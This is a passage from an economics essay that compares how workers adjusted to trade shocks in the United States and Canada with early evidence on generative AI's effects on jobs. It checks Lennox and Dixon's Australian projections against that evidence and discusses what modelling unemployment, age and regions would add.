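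Equilibrium models can be used to estimate the national effect because they include the benefits of cheaper goods and the links between regions. According to the 2021 study, such models show a small overall American gain from trade with China, with losses in some regions. But the standard versions produce only a quarter of the regional variation in income that the researchers found in the data. A model's national estimate can therefore be about right even if its estimates of the differences between regions are badly wrong.

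Some newer models make it harder for workers to adjust. The model by Simon Galle and co-authors limits movement between places, and the one by Ryan Kim and Jonathan Vogel allows people to stay out of work for a long time. In a model by Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and co-authors, the temporary rise in unemployment depends on how weak the labour market was when the shock arrived. Rafael Dix-Carneiro and co-authors let the trade deficit change, which affects how many manufacturing jobs disappear. In the 2025 study, Autor and colleagues conclude that their evidence favours models with little movement between places and persistent joblessness, such as those by Galle and co-authors and by Kim and Vogel.

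### Canada after 1989

Canada's experience was much closer to what the standard models assume. Before its free trade agreement with the United States, Canadian tariffs on American manufactured goods averaged 8.1 per cent, and a quarter of industries had tariffs above 10 per cent. In *The Long and Short of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement*, Trefler (2004) compared the growth of 213 industries in 1988–96 with their growth in 1980–86, to see whether growth had changed more in industries whose tariffs fell further. The comparison allows for the recession of the early 1990s and for shocks that hit the same industries in other countries.

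After Canada and the United States signed their free trade agreement, employment fell by 12 per cent in the industries where Canada cut tariffs most, and output per worker rose by 15 per cent as the least productive plants shrank. In the industries that gained most from American tariff cuts, productivity within plants rose by 14 per cent. Postrel reports in *What happened when two rich countries liberalized trade* that the agreement eliminated about 5 per cent of manufacturing jobs, or 100,000. Trefler found that gains elsewhere in manufacturing replaced those jobs within ten years.

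Economists took time to establish even the size of the early losses. *The Labour Market Consequences of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Gaston and Trefler, 1997) attributed at most 15 per cent of Canada's heavy job losses in 1989–93 to the tariff cuts. Trefler later wrote that all the earlier studies of the agreement, including his own, had used methods that were unreliable for annual data.

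Jobs can return without going to the workers who lost them, as happened in the United States. *The Long-Run Labor Market Effects of the Canada-U.S. Free Trade Agreement* (Kovak and Morrow, 2024) uses the tax records of a tenth of Canadian workers from 1984 to 2004 to compare similar workers whose industries faced different tariff cuts. Larger Canadian cuts led to more layoffs. Among workers at large firms who had a weak attachment to the labour market, for example, a large cut raised the chance of a layoff by 3 percentage points compared with a small one. But over the next 16 years, workers in the industries with larger cuts lost hardly any earnings or years of work overall, because they found jobs in other factories, construction and services.

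Relative to the size of the market, Canada's imports from the United States grew about four times as much as American imports from China, so the Canadian shock was not smaller. Kovak and Morrow instead point to tariffs falling on both sides of the border, which let Canadians who lost work to American imports move to closely related industries that were exporting more to the United States. The tariff cuts also caused no mass layoffs, and industries shrank mainly by hiring fewer workers. Mass layoffs did increase when Chinese imports later grew in Canada, so Canada's labour market does not adjust smoothly to every shock.

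Whether workers adjust to AI may therefore depend on whether related jobs are growing at the same time. In Lennox and Dixon's results for Australia, the largest job losses are among general clerical workers (62,000), while the largest gains are among engineers (47,000) and electricians (35,000). An office clerk would need years of training for either job, which makes the switch much harder than moving from one factory to another.

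### Early evidence on AI and jobs

Studies up to mid-2026 find little effect of AI on total employment or pay, with a disputed exception for young workers. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard asked workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records up to 2024. The effects on earnings and hours were essentially zero, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, a review that argues against broad new regulation of AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the Danish effects at less than 1 per cent. Workplaces that adopted chatbots did reorganise tasks and create new AI-related roles, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026).

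Aldasoro and co-authors found a 4 per cent productivity gain in European firms that adopted AI, but no significant short-run effect on those firms' employment. But firms that adopt AI may take customers from firms that don't, so a study of adopters can miss jobs lost at their competitors.

American surveys also show little disruption. Jonathan Hartley and three co-authors found that 35.9 per cent of American workers used generative AI by December 2025. Wages in exposed occupations had risen slightly, and neither employment nor job openings had fallen significantly. Bharat Chandar used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, and found no systematic difference in employment between more and less exposed workers.

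Chandar, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen found a different result for young workers in records from the payroll company ADP. After the release of ChatGPT, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, while employment of more senior workers was stable. The two American findings can both be right, because such young workers are a small part of the workforce. In Britain, Bouke Klein Teeselink found that exposed firms cut employment and hiring, mostly in junior jobs. But Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis found gains in wages and employment in more exposed American sectors, particularly for younger and more educated workers.

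A relative fall of 16 per cent does not mean that 16 per cent of young workers lost their jobs. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses data from the household survey to compare the change in young workers' employment in highly exposed jobs with the change in other jobs, then subtracts the same comparison for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed jobs fell by roughly 12 per cent, even though the number of young people in those jobs had hardly changed.

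It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. Interest rates were rising sharply when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and employers often respond to a weaker outlook by hiring fewer beginners. However, in the earlier episodes that *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* uses for comparison, employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups. This time the estimate for older workers is positive, though imprecise, which suggests that something new is happening.

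Most of these data, including all the Danish records, predate AI that could do long pieces of work alone. The studies are good evidence that chatbots did not quickly replace large numbers of workers, but much weaker evidence about the agents that followed.

### Comparing the evidence with the projections

The Danish study fits Lennox and Dixon's finding that AI changes tasks far more than it moves people between occupations. Danish workplaces reorganised tasks while hours stayed the same. The results for pay fit less well, because pay rises in nearly every occupation in the model but did not change in Denmark. However, the Danish data cover only the first two years of adoption.

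The model's ranking of occupations is harder to check. In the model, clerical, administrative and sales jobs shrink, while most manual jobs grow, with exceptions such as delivery drivers. The early studies mostly compare occupations by exposure, so they test the predicted decline in the first group more directly than the predicted growth in manual jobs. That growth also depends on the model's investment and export boom, which may not have happened yet.

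Even if the projections are right, they imply very small changes after three years. The hardest-hit office occupations end up 22 per cent smaller than they would have been without AI, or 1.2 per cent a year if the effect is spread evenly over 20 years. Australia's workforce grew by 25 per cent in the decade to 2024, so an occupation that would otherwise have kept pace with the workforce would still grow by about 3 per cent in three years, instead of 7. Other influences on an occupation's size can easily be larger than that difference.

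In Australia, employment growth between ChatGPT's release and February 2026 was about 4 percentage points lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. If the gap kept widening at that pace for 20 years, it would reach about 20 per cent, which is within the range of occupational changes in the model. This match does not confirm the model, because something other than AI may have caused the gap.

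A lack of visible effects would not refute the model either, because its results have no dates and most of the change may come late. Early changes can even be in the opposite direction to later ones, as with wages in Bastani and colleagues' European model until investors add capital.

Some early signs would nevertheless count against the projections. The most important would be if people who leave clerical jobs were still out of work three or four years later, after allowing for retirement and the state of the economy. Full employment in 2045 would still be possible, but in the exposed American regions a gap in the employment rate that had opened by 2010 remained in 2019. It would also count against the projections if former clerks moved mainly into shops and personal services, where the model projects small job losses, instead of into occupations where it projects growth. The ranking would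 look doubtful if employment in highly automatable office jobs grew faster than other employment in several countries while AI use there was rising.

If office jobs fell by 20 per cent within five years, the direction would match the model's prediction, but its results could no longer be read as a 20-year change. If careers last about 40 years, some 2.5 per cent of workers retire each year. A 22 per cent fall spread over 20 years means that an occupation shrinks by 1.2 per cent a year, which can be achieved by hiring fewer beginners, as Canadian industries did. If the same fall came in five years, the occupation would shrink by almost 5 per cent a year, and many people in mid-career would have to leave. The weak hiring of young workers in exposed jobs is what one would expect from the slower adjustment, but it could also be the first stage of the faster one.

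### What slower adjustment would add to a model

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that a comparison of two equilibria leaves out spells of unemployment, skills that do not match the available jobs, and wages that are slow to change. Unemployment can matter a lot without affecting the long-run result. Suppose, for example, that 10,000 clerks lose their jobs, and each year a fixed share of those still out of work find new ones.

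| Share finding work each year | Still out of work after five years | Total years of work lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 300 | 20,000 |
| 20% | about 3,300 | 50,000 |

Nearly everyone eventually works again in both cases, so a comparative static model would give the same result for both. But the cost to the clerks is two and a half times as high in the second case, and so is the cost of any benefits the government pays them for each year out of work. A finance ministry would need a model that includes unemployment to estimate that cost.

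In Lennox and Dixon's model, pay affects both which occupation people choose and which qualification they obtain. If electricians' wages rise by 10 per cent relative to clerks' wages, the ratio of electricians to clerks among people with a given qualification rises by 21 per cent. If a whole qualification becomes 10 per cent more valuable, the number of people who hold it rises by only about 7 per cent relative to others. Lennox and Dixon intend these as long-run responses, because qualifications take time to acquire. In a dynamic model with training periods, electricians would be scarce for several years, their wages would rise further at first, and the construction required for the projected investment boom would take longer.

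Modellers could also distinguish workers by age. A 23-year-old who cannot find an office job can still train as an electrician, but a 55-year-old clerk may not earn back the cost of retraining. Lennox and Dixon's model has no age groups, so it cannot reproduce the differences in the payroll data between young and older workers in the same occupations.

Regional detail would show whether workers live close enough to take the new jobs. Lennox and Dixon project rising employment in mining and falling employment in finance and public administration. Many Australian mines are far from the cities where most office workers live. If people move as little as they did in the exposed American regions, mining companies would have to pay more to attract workers, while former office workers would compete for the jobs left in the cities. Average wages might still rise as projected, but wages would differ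 much more between places.

Economists would have to estimate the numbers these additions require from workers' past moves between jobs and places. Canada after 1989 and the United States after 2000 would give very different estimates, and nobody yet knows which case AI's effects will resemble more.
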